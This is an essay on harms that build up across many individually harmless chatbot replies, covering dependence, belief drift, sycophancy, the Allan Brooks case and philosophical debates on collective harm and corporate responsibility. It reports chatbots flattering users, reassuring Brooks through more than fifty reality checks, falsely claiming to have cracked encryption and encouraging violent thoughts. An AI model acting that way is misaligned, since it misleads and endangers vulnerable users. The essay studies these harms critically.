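# Assigning responsibility for harms that exist only across many individually harmless AI outputs

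## Harms that appear only across many chatbot replies

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text. People use them for recipes, coursework, legal letters and company. A third of the 2,028 people in a representative British survey had used one for emotional support, companionship or social conversation, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

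The companies behind these programs test them for safety, often one reply at a time. In this output-level review a person, or more often a second language model, reads a reply and decides whether it breaks a rule, for example by encouraging self-harm. That works when the harm sits inside a reply. An aggregate harm is one that many outputs cause together, although none of them is harmful when a reviewer judges it alone. A harm is aggregate if it meets three conditions:

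1. Each reply would pass a competent reviewer who sees only that reply.
2. The replies together leave someone worse off.
3. Removing any one reply would change nothing noticeable.

Requiring every reply to be acceptable on its own excludes ordinary bad outputs, such as instructions for suicide. Requiring that someone end up worse off excludes changes that do no harm, since a good assistant may leave a person more confident or less lonely. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, insist that an assessment must name the adverse outcome before it calls a change a harm. The condition about removal excludes a conversation in which one reply is decisive and the other 999 are filler. It also raises the old puzzle of which reply was wrong if none of them makes a difference. Derek Parfit's example of this puzzle is a group of torturers who each add a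 pain too small to feel.

Social workers and police officers dealt with harms of this kind long before chatbots, and Peart and colleagues collect several examples. According to an analysis of neglect in 645 British serious case reviews, the damage builds up over the long term and is easy to minimise. Coercive control, a form of domestic abuse that combines isolation, intimidation and control, is a crime in England and Wales only when the abuser repeats or continues the behaviour. In six reviews identified by a Home Office analysis of domestic homicides, practitioners said they might have assessed the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some of those cases, police had assessed each incident on its own, as output-level review does with chatbot replies.

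### Dependence, belief drift and radicalisation

Dependence is reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships, activities or skills. Long hours alone do not establish it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) study 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. For them, the key question is whether an AI companion supplements human support or pushes out sleep, schoolwork and friends. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) summarise a typical story in which a socially isolated user described about a year of addiction to an AI and began to think of quitting after one reply they found "gross and triggering". Any reviewer could object to that reply, but it is harder to object to the replies from the year before it.

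It is still unclear how common this is. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community about AI companionship, found emotional dependency or addiction in 9.5% of posts and no mention of harm in 71%. These figures can't be used to estimate a rate for all users, because they cover only people who chose to post in such a community.

Belief drift is a gradual change of belief over many exchanges that no single exchange accounts for. Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent 300 hours talking to it and came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. The New York Times analysed his transcript in an investigation republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks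 had asked for a reality check more than fifty times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He skipped meals, slept little and wrote to security agencies. He later told Michigan Public (2026) that he had had suicidal thoughts. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who looked at the conversation, found the psychological harm clear but said, "It's never that disturbing, the transcript itself."

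Radicalisation is belief drift towards an extremist cause or towards violence, and the evidence for it is thinner. The nearest case is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), in which Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied the logs of 19 people with reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of them came to believe that the AI was sentient, that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was committing genocide, and that its employees therefore had to die. This person died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. The case looks more like delusion with a political target than recruitment to a movement. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) uses simulated users, which are programs that play a person so that researchers can test long conversations. Some of them played incels, men who define themselves by their lack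 of a sexual partner and often blame women for it. The companion app Replika gave these personas harmful replies mainly in ideologically charged scenarios.

None of these cases consists only of harmless replies. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had cracked industry-standard encryption and that a national security agency was probably watching him. In the logs that Moore and colleagues read, the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them. A competent reviewer would have stopped each of those replies on its own. When every reply would pass review, there is no damning reply to show a journalist, so the known cases are bound to include some replies that would fail. It is still unclear in each case how much of the damage came from the replies that would pass.

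### Why passable replies can all lean the same way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It arises partly because models are trained on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbot messages in their logs. The logs all come from people with reported harm, so the figure cannot be used to judge how much worse these conversations were than ordinary ones.

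Sycophantic replies can lead a user to a false belief even when every reply is true. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who starts undecided on a yes-or-no question and updates by the rules of probability. In each round, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot holds two pieces of evidence, each with a three-in-five chance of pointing to the true answer. In sycophantic rounds, the chatbot accurately reports whichever piece best supports the user's opinion, but the user assumes it chooses impartially. After 100 rounds, some simulated users had become at least 99% sure of the false answer. This happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Because the parameters are arbitrary and the user is idealised, the result shows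 that this can happen but not how often it happens to real people.

Memory, which stores details from earlier chats for use in later ones, extends the process over weeks. OpenAI added memory across chats to ChatGPT in February 2025 and left it on by default. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the Brooks transcript, told the Times that with memory on, a fresh chat is "actually not fresh". Remembered preferences can improve later advice, but mistaken assumptions persist just as well, as Li and colleagues note.

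### One user, many users, several systems

In the simplest structure, one system sends many replies to one user, as with Brooks. The evidence is in the trajectory, meaning the sequence of exchanges between the user and the system and how both change over time. One company holds most of the written record.

Tiny effects can also spread over many users. Suppose a chatbot raises each user's chance of skipping a vaccination by a tenth of a percentage point. Among 100 million users, that would mean 100,000 extra missed vaccinations, but nobody who missed one could show that the chatbot was the reason. Only a comparison between groups could reveal the effect, and the average would be the same whether the chatbot had slightly influenced everyone or completely changed the decisions of a few. Chandra and colleagues have the second case in mind when they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: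 "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

A user may talk to one assistant at work, another at home and a companion app at night, so that no company holds the whole record. A second system can also correct a false belief that the first encouraged. Brooks stopped believing in his discovery when he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being real near zero. But when the Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation and asked for the next reply, both replied much as ChatGPT had.

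### How small effects accumulate, or fail to

Accumulation is additive when the total harm is the sum of small amounts contributed by each reply. It has a threshold when nothing bad happens until the total passes some level, as when a person becomes sure enough of a false belief about vaccines to cancel an appointment. The reply that pushes the total past that level may look like the cause, though it is no different from the earlier ones. Accumulation depends on order when the same replies in a different sequence would have had a different effect. Gemini's two responses to Brooks's theory suggest how much order can matter. Gemini rejected the theory when all of it was presented in one opening message, but went along with it when Gemini joined the conversation halfway through.

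In an invented example of the additive kind, a user holds a false belief with probability 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are about −2.20. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, and each exchange adds 0.02. The first exchange raises the probability to about 10.2%, a change nobody would notice. After 200 exchanges, the log-odds are −2.20 + 200 × 0.02 = 1.80, and the probability is about 86%. Removing any one of the 200 exchanges would still leave it at about 86%.

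If people forget, so that 5% of the accumulated effect fades before each exchange adds its 0.02, the total stops growing at 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4, where the loss equals the gain. Further exchanges then leave the log-odds at −1.80 and the belief at about 14%.

| Share of the accumulated effect that fades at each exchange | Belief after 200 exchanges | Level it finally approaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 100% |
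| 0.5% | 58% | 86% |
| 1% | 39% | 45% |
| 5% | 14% | 14% |

The replies are identical in every row. Whether they change the user's mind or only nudge it briefly depends on how quickly the user forgets, which the transcript doesn't show. Replies that push the other way also matter. Without any fading, if one exchange in four subtracts 0.02 instead of adding it, the belief after 200 exchanges is 45%.

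A long conversation full of mild flattery is a reason to look for cumulative harm, but that harm still has to be shown. There is also some evidence against the idea that much harm appears only across replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored mental-health conversations both as wholes and exchange by exchange. The average exchange score closely tracked the score for the whole, as one would expect if bad conversations mostly consist of visibly bad replies. However, the scores rate the chatbot's conduct, so they could miss changes in a user's beliefs or habits.

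### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues argue that safety work focuses on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimates harms that depend on a history of use. They call this trajectory neglect and give three reasons why such harms are hard to see.

Harms that build up across many replies are harder to notice, attribute and measure than a single dangerous answer. Anyone can copy and share a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of willingness to consider other views leaves nothing comparable to share. If a user grows isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it out of isolation, or both. Attribution was difficult in Brooks's case even with the full transcript available. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was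 significant, while his own therapist thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. Researchers can test outputs for a target behaviour using a scoring procedure that others can repeat, but to study users they have to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline. The average result may hide harm to a subgroup, and a badly designed search through subgroups will find effects that don't exist.

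Their essay is a position paper and does not measure how much attention such harms get or how often they occur. Its most useful point is that finding no unacceptable reply in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. This holds even for long test conversations if the evaluator grades only the last answer. Conversely, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, states explicitly that a single violating response need not harm a user. It measures precursors of harm, and observing the harm itself would require following users over time.

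### How much the reviewer sees

A serious objection to the whole concept is that the replies may look harmless only because the reviewer hasn't seen the full history. With that history, the same reviewer would see that the two-hundredth reply praising a man who has stopped eating is plainly bad.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate health and financial advice on a seven-point safety scale, first without information about the user and then with a user profile. For highly vulnerable users, the ratings of the same replies fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Because a language model did the rating and no experts checked it, the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

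Peart and colleagues scripted a user who asks for everyday help over 21 messages and lets slip five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one at a time along the way. Mental health support workers specified the response they expected, and spreading out the signs almost never changed their view. The chatbots did much worse when the signs were spread out. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3–6% when they were scattered. Claude Opus 5 dropped from 97% to 87%. A cheerful recipe at message 21 would seem fine on its own, but the support workers would not have passed it given the earlier messages.

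If the objection is right, much aggregate harm is ordinary harm from individual replies, which reviewers miss because they see too little of the conversation history. Blame is then easier to place, because a particular reply should have been different and a company that held the history could have known it. Auditors could address the problem by showing reviewers more of that history.

The objection is probably right about a large share of real cases, including Brooks's, but it does not settle the rest. In the log-odds example without fading, the first hundred exchanges raise the belief from 10% to 45%. A reviewer with the full history will object at some point, but the replies before that point contributed to the rise and were harmless when the system sent them. A chat log also omits the user's other sources of advice and the events of the user's life. When one person uses several systems,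 nobody has the complete history. When a tiny effect is spread over millions of users, each person's complete history can contain nothing wrong. The objection is therefore strongest for one system and one user, and it hardly applies to effects across a population. The test specifies a reviewer who sees only the reply because whether a reply counts as harmless depends on what the reviewer can see.

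Providers have begun to look beyond a single chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one chat to another for a limited time. The company reports that safe responses in its hardest tests across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The work covers only those dangers, not dependence or belief drift. Reviewers may also fail to use the context they receive. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 automated judges and found them broadly unlikely to revise a verdict when the context departed from their prior assumptions.

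### The parties

The provider is the company that develops a model or AI service and controls its training, memory and updates. The deployer is a business that builds or offers a product on a provider's model, such as a companion app with a named character. OpenAI was both provider and deployer in Brooks's case. When the two are separate companies, the deployer may know what the product is for and who uses it, while the provider decides how readily the underlying model agrees with people.

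The user chooses to return, decides what to disclose and can often switch memory off, though a person in the state Brooks was in would struggle to do so. Relatives and friends may also suffer from the harm, and some have sued providers. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) credits relatives, friends and clinicians with providing the friction and doubt that chatbots tend not to provide. They do not always do so, however. Brooks's best friend of twenty years texted back "You might be onto something!" after looking at a screenshot of the theory.

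Experts see a mismatch between the people exposed to AI risks and the organisations able to reduce them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on 24 kinds of risk. The specialists judged users and the affected public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers asked them who should address broad categories of risk, which is easier to agree on than who is responsible for what happened to one man in Toronto.

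## Whether harmless acts can add up to a wrong

Suppose that every reply to a user like Allan Brooks had passed review, and that leaving out any one of them would have changed nothing. The provider could then defend each reply on the grounds that it did no harm. Philosophers call this a no-difference argument and have spent decades trying to explain where it goes wrong, though a few think it holds in some cases.

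### Parfit's torturers

The classic discussion is Derek Parfit's *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his case the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe. In the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each machine still gets a thousand turns, so the victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

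In Parfit's Bad Old Days case, each torturer clearly does wrong by putting one person in severe pain. Parfit thinks the Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly, and that anyone who excuses them has made a mistake in "moral mathematics".

One such mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of the total. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, each person's share is twenty lives, which looks better than going elsewhere to save ten people single-handed. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, and the ten people die. An equal share doesn't measure what matters, which is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what happens if they don't. Likewise, dividing a harm by the thousand replies in a chat log doesn't give the effect of any one reply.

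If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither gunman made a difference to whether he died. Counting only the effects of single acts would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's principle C7 avoids this mistake by holding that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

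The other mistakes are ignoring tiny chances and ignoring effects that are very small or imperceptible, even when they affect many people. If engineers ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance of a fault in each of many reactor parts, there would fairly soon be a catastrophe.

Parfit has a separate argument about imperceptible effects. A thousand men lie in the desert with agonising thirst, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will share it out equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. The cart already holds a hundred pints, and no man could notice another thousandth. If a change that nobody can notice cannot relieve thirst at all, then 101 pints leave the men no better off than 100, and the same holds for every pint after that. It seems to follow that a full pint is no better for each man than a tenth of a pint. That is absurd,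 so one of the assumptions must be false. Parfit thinks a pain can get worse by less than the sufferer can notice. Someone who denies this must accept that the last step in a series can be better than the first even though no step is better than the one before it, and therefore that a set of acts can do harm although none of its members does. Either way, an act can be wrong because of effects that nobody could perceive.

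Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts that conclusion but calls the three main arguments for it "highly questionable", including the one about unnoticeable changes in pain. That dispute matters less for chatbots than for torture, because a false belief or a neglected friendship can leave someone worse off well before it causes any pain. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) finds the idea of imperceptible pain hard to take seriously, but even he allows that other parts of a person's well-being might change by imperceptible amounts.

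### Which case a chatbot resembles

A provider that sends a thousand replies to one user is roughly like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who decided a thousand times to turn the switch, but the provider has a weaker excuse. Nobody there decides to send each reply. Its staff decide how to train the model, whether memory is on by default and when to release an update, and each of those decisions shapes all the replies at once. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) makes a similar point about driving. One short pleasure drive may do no measurable harm, but a critic can object to a year's worth of driving. A decision to release a model that agrees too readily can make a large difference, and seeing this requires no theory of imperceptible harm. The no-difference argument applies only if each reply is judged separately, which is the wrong way to judge a single provider.

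The Harmless Torturers are a better match when one person uses several companies' chatbots. Each company's whole contribution might be too small to matter, and each could truthfully say that the user would have ended up just as badly off without it. Spiekermann considers the problem much harder when many agents each act once, because no agent has a longer pattern of conduct to criticise. Real providers rarely fit that description, though. Each Harmless Torturer has a thousand victims and each large provider has millions of users, so a contribution too small to notice in one person's life may be large in total.

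Parfit's Single Torturer case also fits the dispute about Brooks's mental health. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and natural causes have already put the victims in about as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would. Knowing this, he presses the button once. Parfit thinks he acts wrongly, since it shouldn't matter whether he adds to harm done by other people or by nature. A provider that points to a user's mania or cannabis use is making the torturer's defence. The illness may explain most of the harm without excusing whatever the provider added. Parfit admits that some people see the case differently. Also, unlike the torturer, a provider often doesn't know what state its user is in.

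The comparison with torture is also unfair to providers in more obvious ways. The switch does nothing except cause pain, whereas replies are useful, users ask for them, and the provider has no wish to hurt anyone. Kagan's example of a polluting factory is closer. Its owner wants the profit and would be happy to make it without polluting. Kagan condemns the pollution only if the harm outweighs the good and there was a safer way to run the factory. For chatbots, much depends on whether there is a safer alternative. A flattering reply usually has one, because the chatbot could give the same recipe or legal letter without the flattery, so the usefulness of the letter doesn't justify the flattery. This argument is harder to make about a companion app whose warmth comforts a lonely user but also keeps them up until three in the morning.

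Lack of intent doesn't help the provider much either. Parfit's principle for the Harmless Torturers, C12, requires them to know what their acts will do together and to believe that enough others will act, but not to want the result.

### Small chances of a large harm

Kagan tries to do without principles about groups. He defends consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences, and thinks the consequences of single acts are enough. Suppose a thousand acts together cause a harm of size 1,000, and one unknown act among them triggers it. Each act then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm of 1,000, so its expected harm is 1. The act is not worth doing if it also does good worth 0.3, but it is if the good is worth 1.2.

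His main example is buying a chicken. A butcher orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25, so a shopper has a 1-in-25 chance of sending 25 more birds to a factory farm, or one bird per purchase on average. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any of them, not just the 25th, could have prevented the order by not buying. If 67 do, none of them could have, because 66 sales would also have led to two orders. The relevant chance is therefore the chance that the day's total is a multiple of 25.

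The invented log-odds example, in which each exchange nudges a user towards a false belief, works in the same way. Suppose the user cancels a vaccination once their confidence in the belief passes 50%, which, without forgetting, happens at the 110th exchange. If the conversation ends there, every exchange was necessary for the cancellation, but if it continues to 200, no single exchange was, because the other 199 would still have been enough.

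The argument relies on the shopper's ignorance, which creates a problem for anyone who applies it reply by reply. Kagan concedes that if reliable informants told him exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, his own purchase would do no harm and a consequentialist could not object to it. A provider has the conversation logs, so by the 180th exchange it might be able to tell that the user is far past the threshold and that one more flattering reply will change nothing. The provider would then have a better excuse as the conversation got worse. The sensible response is to compare the expected harm of the design that produces such conversations with that of a different design.

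Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, shows that Kagan's sum can also go wrong without such precise information. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 5,000 more the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, someone who buys a shirt should expect to cause about one extra shirt to be printed. But the chance that sales will land on exactly 18,001 is practically zero, far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically zero too. Knowing that a threshold exists is therefore not enough to work out an act's expected effect. For belief drift or dependence, working out the expected harm of a reply would take data on where users start, how fast they move and where harm begins.

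Julia Nefsky, a longtime critic of Kagan's approach, presents a dilemma in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. She imagines Ms Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives her grandmother's old car to the woods to hike. If the chance that one drive worsens the climate is too small to outweigh its pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong. If the chance is big enough to make her Sunday drive wrong, Green's trip is wrong too, provided the emissions and enjoyment are the same. Both conclusions are hard to accept. Similarly, a companion app designed to flatter and an assistant that once tells a nervous student her essay is lovely could send the same sentence with the same expected harm, and the difference between them would be in their other messages.

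The Sunday drive example comes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005), which accepts the sceptical verdict. He considers a series of moral principles and finds none that forbids a single drive for fun, since the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harms of climate change. He thinks governments have the duty to act and citizens should press them to do so. This argument gives a large provider little defence. It applies to someone whose conduct is a tiny part of what billions of people do, and a company that sets the defaults for hundreds of millions of users looks more like the government than the driver. A small deployer with a few hundred users and no say over the underlying model could use the argument more plausibly.

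### Whether every step can be harmless

Kagan's sum works only if there is a threshold, and the Harmless Torturers case doesn't seem to have one because the current rises in tiny steps. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. At level 0, the victim would say he is not in pain. If level 1 feels exactly the same, he must give the same answer there. If every level felt the same as the one before it, he would still say no at level 1,000, where he is in agony and would obviously say yes. So his answer must change at some level, and that level must feel different from the one before it.

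Nefsky argued in 2011 that this reasoning is too quick, and Spiekermann agrees. In a row of colour patches, each patch can look the same as the next even though the first and last are plainly different. Pain may work the same way. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr 2024) argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind, but that the victim may be unable to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter, crossing the threshold may do no harm that matters.

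*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) avoids most of this with a lottery. In its example, a machine picks a number from 0 to 999 at random. Under one plan, the victim gets a shock at that level. Under the other, the shock is one level higher. Whatever number comes up, the victim couldn't tell the two shocks apart, so the no-difference argument implies that it is fine to choose the higher one. But both plans give the same 1-in-1,000 chance of each level from 1 to 999. They differ only in the remaining 1-in-1,000 chance, which is of no shock under the lower plan and of the worst shock under the higher plan. The higher plan is clearly worse, so not every step up can be harmless.

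Elga credits Zach Barnett with an earlier version that uses many people instead of many possible outcomes, which suits chatbots well. Suppose a thousand users are spread evenly along a thousand steps towards dependence, and an update moves each of them one step further. None of them could tell, but one fewer user is now at the beginning and one more is at the very end. Critics have questioned the principles about group welfare behind Barnett's version, so Elga uses only one victim. Neither version answers Budolfson's objection, because he can grant that some step does harm and still say that the chance of taking that step is negligible.

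### Contributing without making a difference

With several providers there may be no single design to blame, so C7 seems the obvious principle to use, but applying it requires deciding which acts belong to the set. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act that made no difference to the harm should count among the acts that caused it. Parfit tried defining the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the 200-exchange conversation, that would be the smallest set of exchanges whose removal brings the belief back below 50%. That set has 91 exchanges, but any 91 will do, and there is no reason to choose one set over another. Nefsky reports that Parfit later admitted his definitions left out the acts he was trying to capture.

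Christopher Kutz argues instead that people act together when each intends to do their part in a shared project, and that each is then accountable for what the project causes. Nefsky retells his example of two friends having a picnic. One ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it while the other is getting drinks from the car. The friend at the car did nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology. This account covers a provider and a deployer that build a companion app together, but not rival providers whose products happen to reach the same user, because they have no shared project.

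Nefsky's own answer, in her dissertation *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, similarly argues that a single act can be a cause of a harm by making the harm more secure, which roughly means harder to avert. In the log-odds example, this could mean that the user would stay above 50% even if 40 exchanges were removed after 150, or 90 after 200. The last fifty exchanges didn't decide whether the user held the false belief, but they made it much harder for a friend or another chatbot to talk the user out of it. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* draws the moral conclusion that people have a reason not to make a harm more secure, even if there is no fact about whether their act changed the outcome. This seems the most promising account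 of cases where several providers serve one user, since nobody has to find the decisive reply. It remains open how much weight such a reason has against the usefulness of the replies. Courts have their own tests of causation and may not adopt this account.

### The user who agrees to every step

Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a case with the same structure within one person's life. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, a change he can't feel, and collect $10,000. He may never turn it down. Each step looks worthwhile, but he ends up in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. Quinn advises him to pick a reasonable stopping point beforehand and stick to it, although one more step will look worthwhile when he gets there.

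Someone who spends another hour with a chatbot every evening may be making the same series of bargains. Agreeing to each hour doesn't mean they agreed to a year of such evenings, so "the user asked for it" is a weak defence against a complaint about the whole year.

It isn't worthless, however. Unlike the self-torturer, many users can go back by deleting the app or switching off its memory, and Brooks stopped believing his theory after showing it to another chatbot. In one respect users are worse off than Quinn's man. He can try out different settings at the start of each week and compare them, so he knows what he is heading for, but a chatbot user can't preview the effects of another year of use. The provider may have records of thousands of people who have already gone that far, which would make it better placed than the user to choose a stopping point or give a warning.

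### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Even when a provider's conduct is shown to be wrong, it can be hard to identify the person responsible. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He argued for judging each official by what that person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, rather than automatically blaming whoever was at the top or blaming only the organisation as a whole.

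Many people at a chatbot company shape how the chatbot behaves. Raters prefer agreeable replies, engineers train a model on the ratings, a product manager turns memory on by default, and a safety team tests replies one at a time, as its job requires. All of them may do their work well. Someone applying Thompson's approach would still ask, for example, whether the safety team realised that its tests couldn't detect slow changes and whether it told anyone.

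In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. He concluded that because the makers of a machine that learns can't always do so, nobody will be responsible for some of what it does.

Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that if such a gap appears, it will be because people chose arrangements that leave one, not because the technology forced them to. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) goes further and denies that the gap exists, arguing that the ways people already hold one another to account can cope with learning machines. A plainer answer to Matthias is that whoever chose to release a product they couldn't predict can answer for that choice.

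Aggregate harm is an awkward example for Matthias. Nobody could have predicted what ChatGPT would tell Brooks on a particular night, but a general tendency to agree with users is much easier to foresee, because testers can measure it over thousands of conversations. It is still hard to predict which users will come to harm.

### The company as an agent

If the wrong lies in a design that no single employee chose, the company itself may be to blame. Peter French defended the view that companies can be blamed in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a company's rules about who decides what turn the acts of many employees into a decision that belongs to the company. The company's reasons for that decision may differ from the private reasons of anyone who voted.

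Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), give a more exact argument, which starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company's policy is to hold back a feature if it increases dependence and that dependence would harm users. Three executives vote:

| | Does it increase dependence? | Would that harm users? | Hold it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive B | Yes | No | No |
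| Executive C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each executive's are consistent. If the company follows the last column, it releases a feature that is harmful by its own majority's findings, and B and C can each honestly say they saw no reason to stop it. To avoid this, the company has to reason as a unit, for example by voting on the two questions and applying its policy to the results. It would then hold the feature back against the wishes of two of its three executives. List and Pettit conclude that a group organised in this way can have judgments that aren't simply those of its members. They hold such a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has access to the evidence for judging the options, and has the control needed to act on its judgment. Large AI providers appear to meet these conditions.

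Manuel Velasquez objected in 1983 that companies act only through people, so the blame should go to the people. Fining a company also raises a practical worry, since shareholders bear the fine and the executives may keep their jobs. List and Pettit don't treat corporate responsibility as a substitute for personal responsibility, and it need not be one. If B ignored a report on dependence before voting, B is to blame for that whatever happens to the company.

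### What the provider knew

Nearly all these positions make responsibility depend on knowledge, in different ways.

| Position | The provider knew the pattern | It could have known | It could not have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit, on sets of acts | Wrong to continue, even if other providers also contribute | C12 doesn't apply; failing to find out may be a separate wrong | C12 doesn't apply |
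| Kagan, on expected harm | Wrong if a safer design would have done better overall | Depends on the risk its evidence supported | No objection if nothing pointed to a risk |
| Budolfson and Sinnott-Armstrong | A single reply may be fine; the whole design need not be | The same | The same, but with no grounds for blame |
| Gunnemyr, on security | Had a reason to stop, even if the user was past the threshold | Had that reason without noticing it | Was a cause, but without fault |
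| Matthias | No gap | No gap if prediction and control were possible | Nobody is responsible |
| List and Pettit | The company is responsible, even if no employee saw the whole pattern | Responsible if it had access to the evidence | Not responsible |

Responsibility is easy to assign when a provider knew that its individually harmless outputs added up to harm. The outputs' usefulness may still justify some of what the provider did, but only where it couldn't have provided the same benefit more safely.

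Most real disputes will be about a provider that could have known about the harm. If it keeps every log but reviews replies only one at a time, it is responsible for its own ignorance, and a principle like C12 that excuses it for not knowing is too lenient. Kagan's arithmetic handles this case better. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a design seriously harms one user in 10,000, and the product has 100 million users. The expected harm is 100 people, which would justify a fairly expensive study before release. A provider that skips the study exposes its users to that risk, even if it never calculates it. It is less clear how thoroughly a provider must investigate, and the answer depends partly on whether it owes its users anything like the loyalty that a fiduciary owes a client.

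A provider that could not have known about the harm isn't to blame, though Kutz's picnic suggests that it may still owe the user an apology or some help. This defense is most plausible for a company that sees only its own part of a user's conversations with several systems, or for a deployer without access to the logs. It is much less plausible for the maker of a popular general chatbot. Since newspapers began reporting cases like Brooks's, such a company can't claim that the possibility was unforeseen, even if it didn't know which of its users were in trouble.

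## Testing whether repeated use causes dependence and loneliness

A provider can know that its product harms people only if someone has measured the harm, and a correlation between AI use and loneliness does not show that the use caused the loneliness. In a January 2026 survey by CRÉDOC (2026), a French research centre that studies living conditions, 23% of people under 40 used an AI for psychological support or as a friend or lover. Such use was associated with distress and loneliness. But the loneliness may have come first, or a divorce or a move to a new city could have caused both the loneliness and the AI use.

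Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a survey of 1,131 heavier users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. It concludes that confiding in chatbots made some of them feel worse, but a single survey can't show that confiding was the cause.

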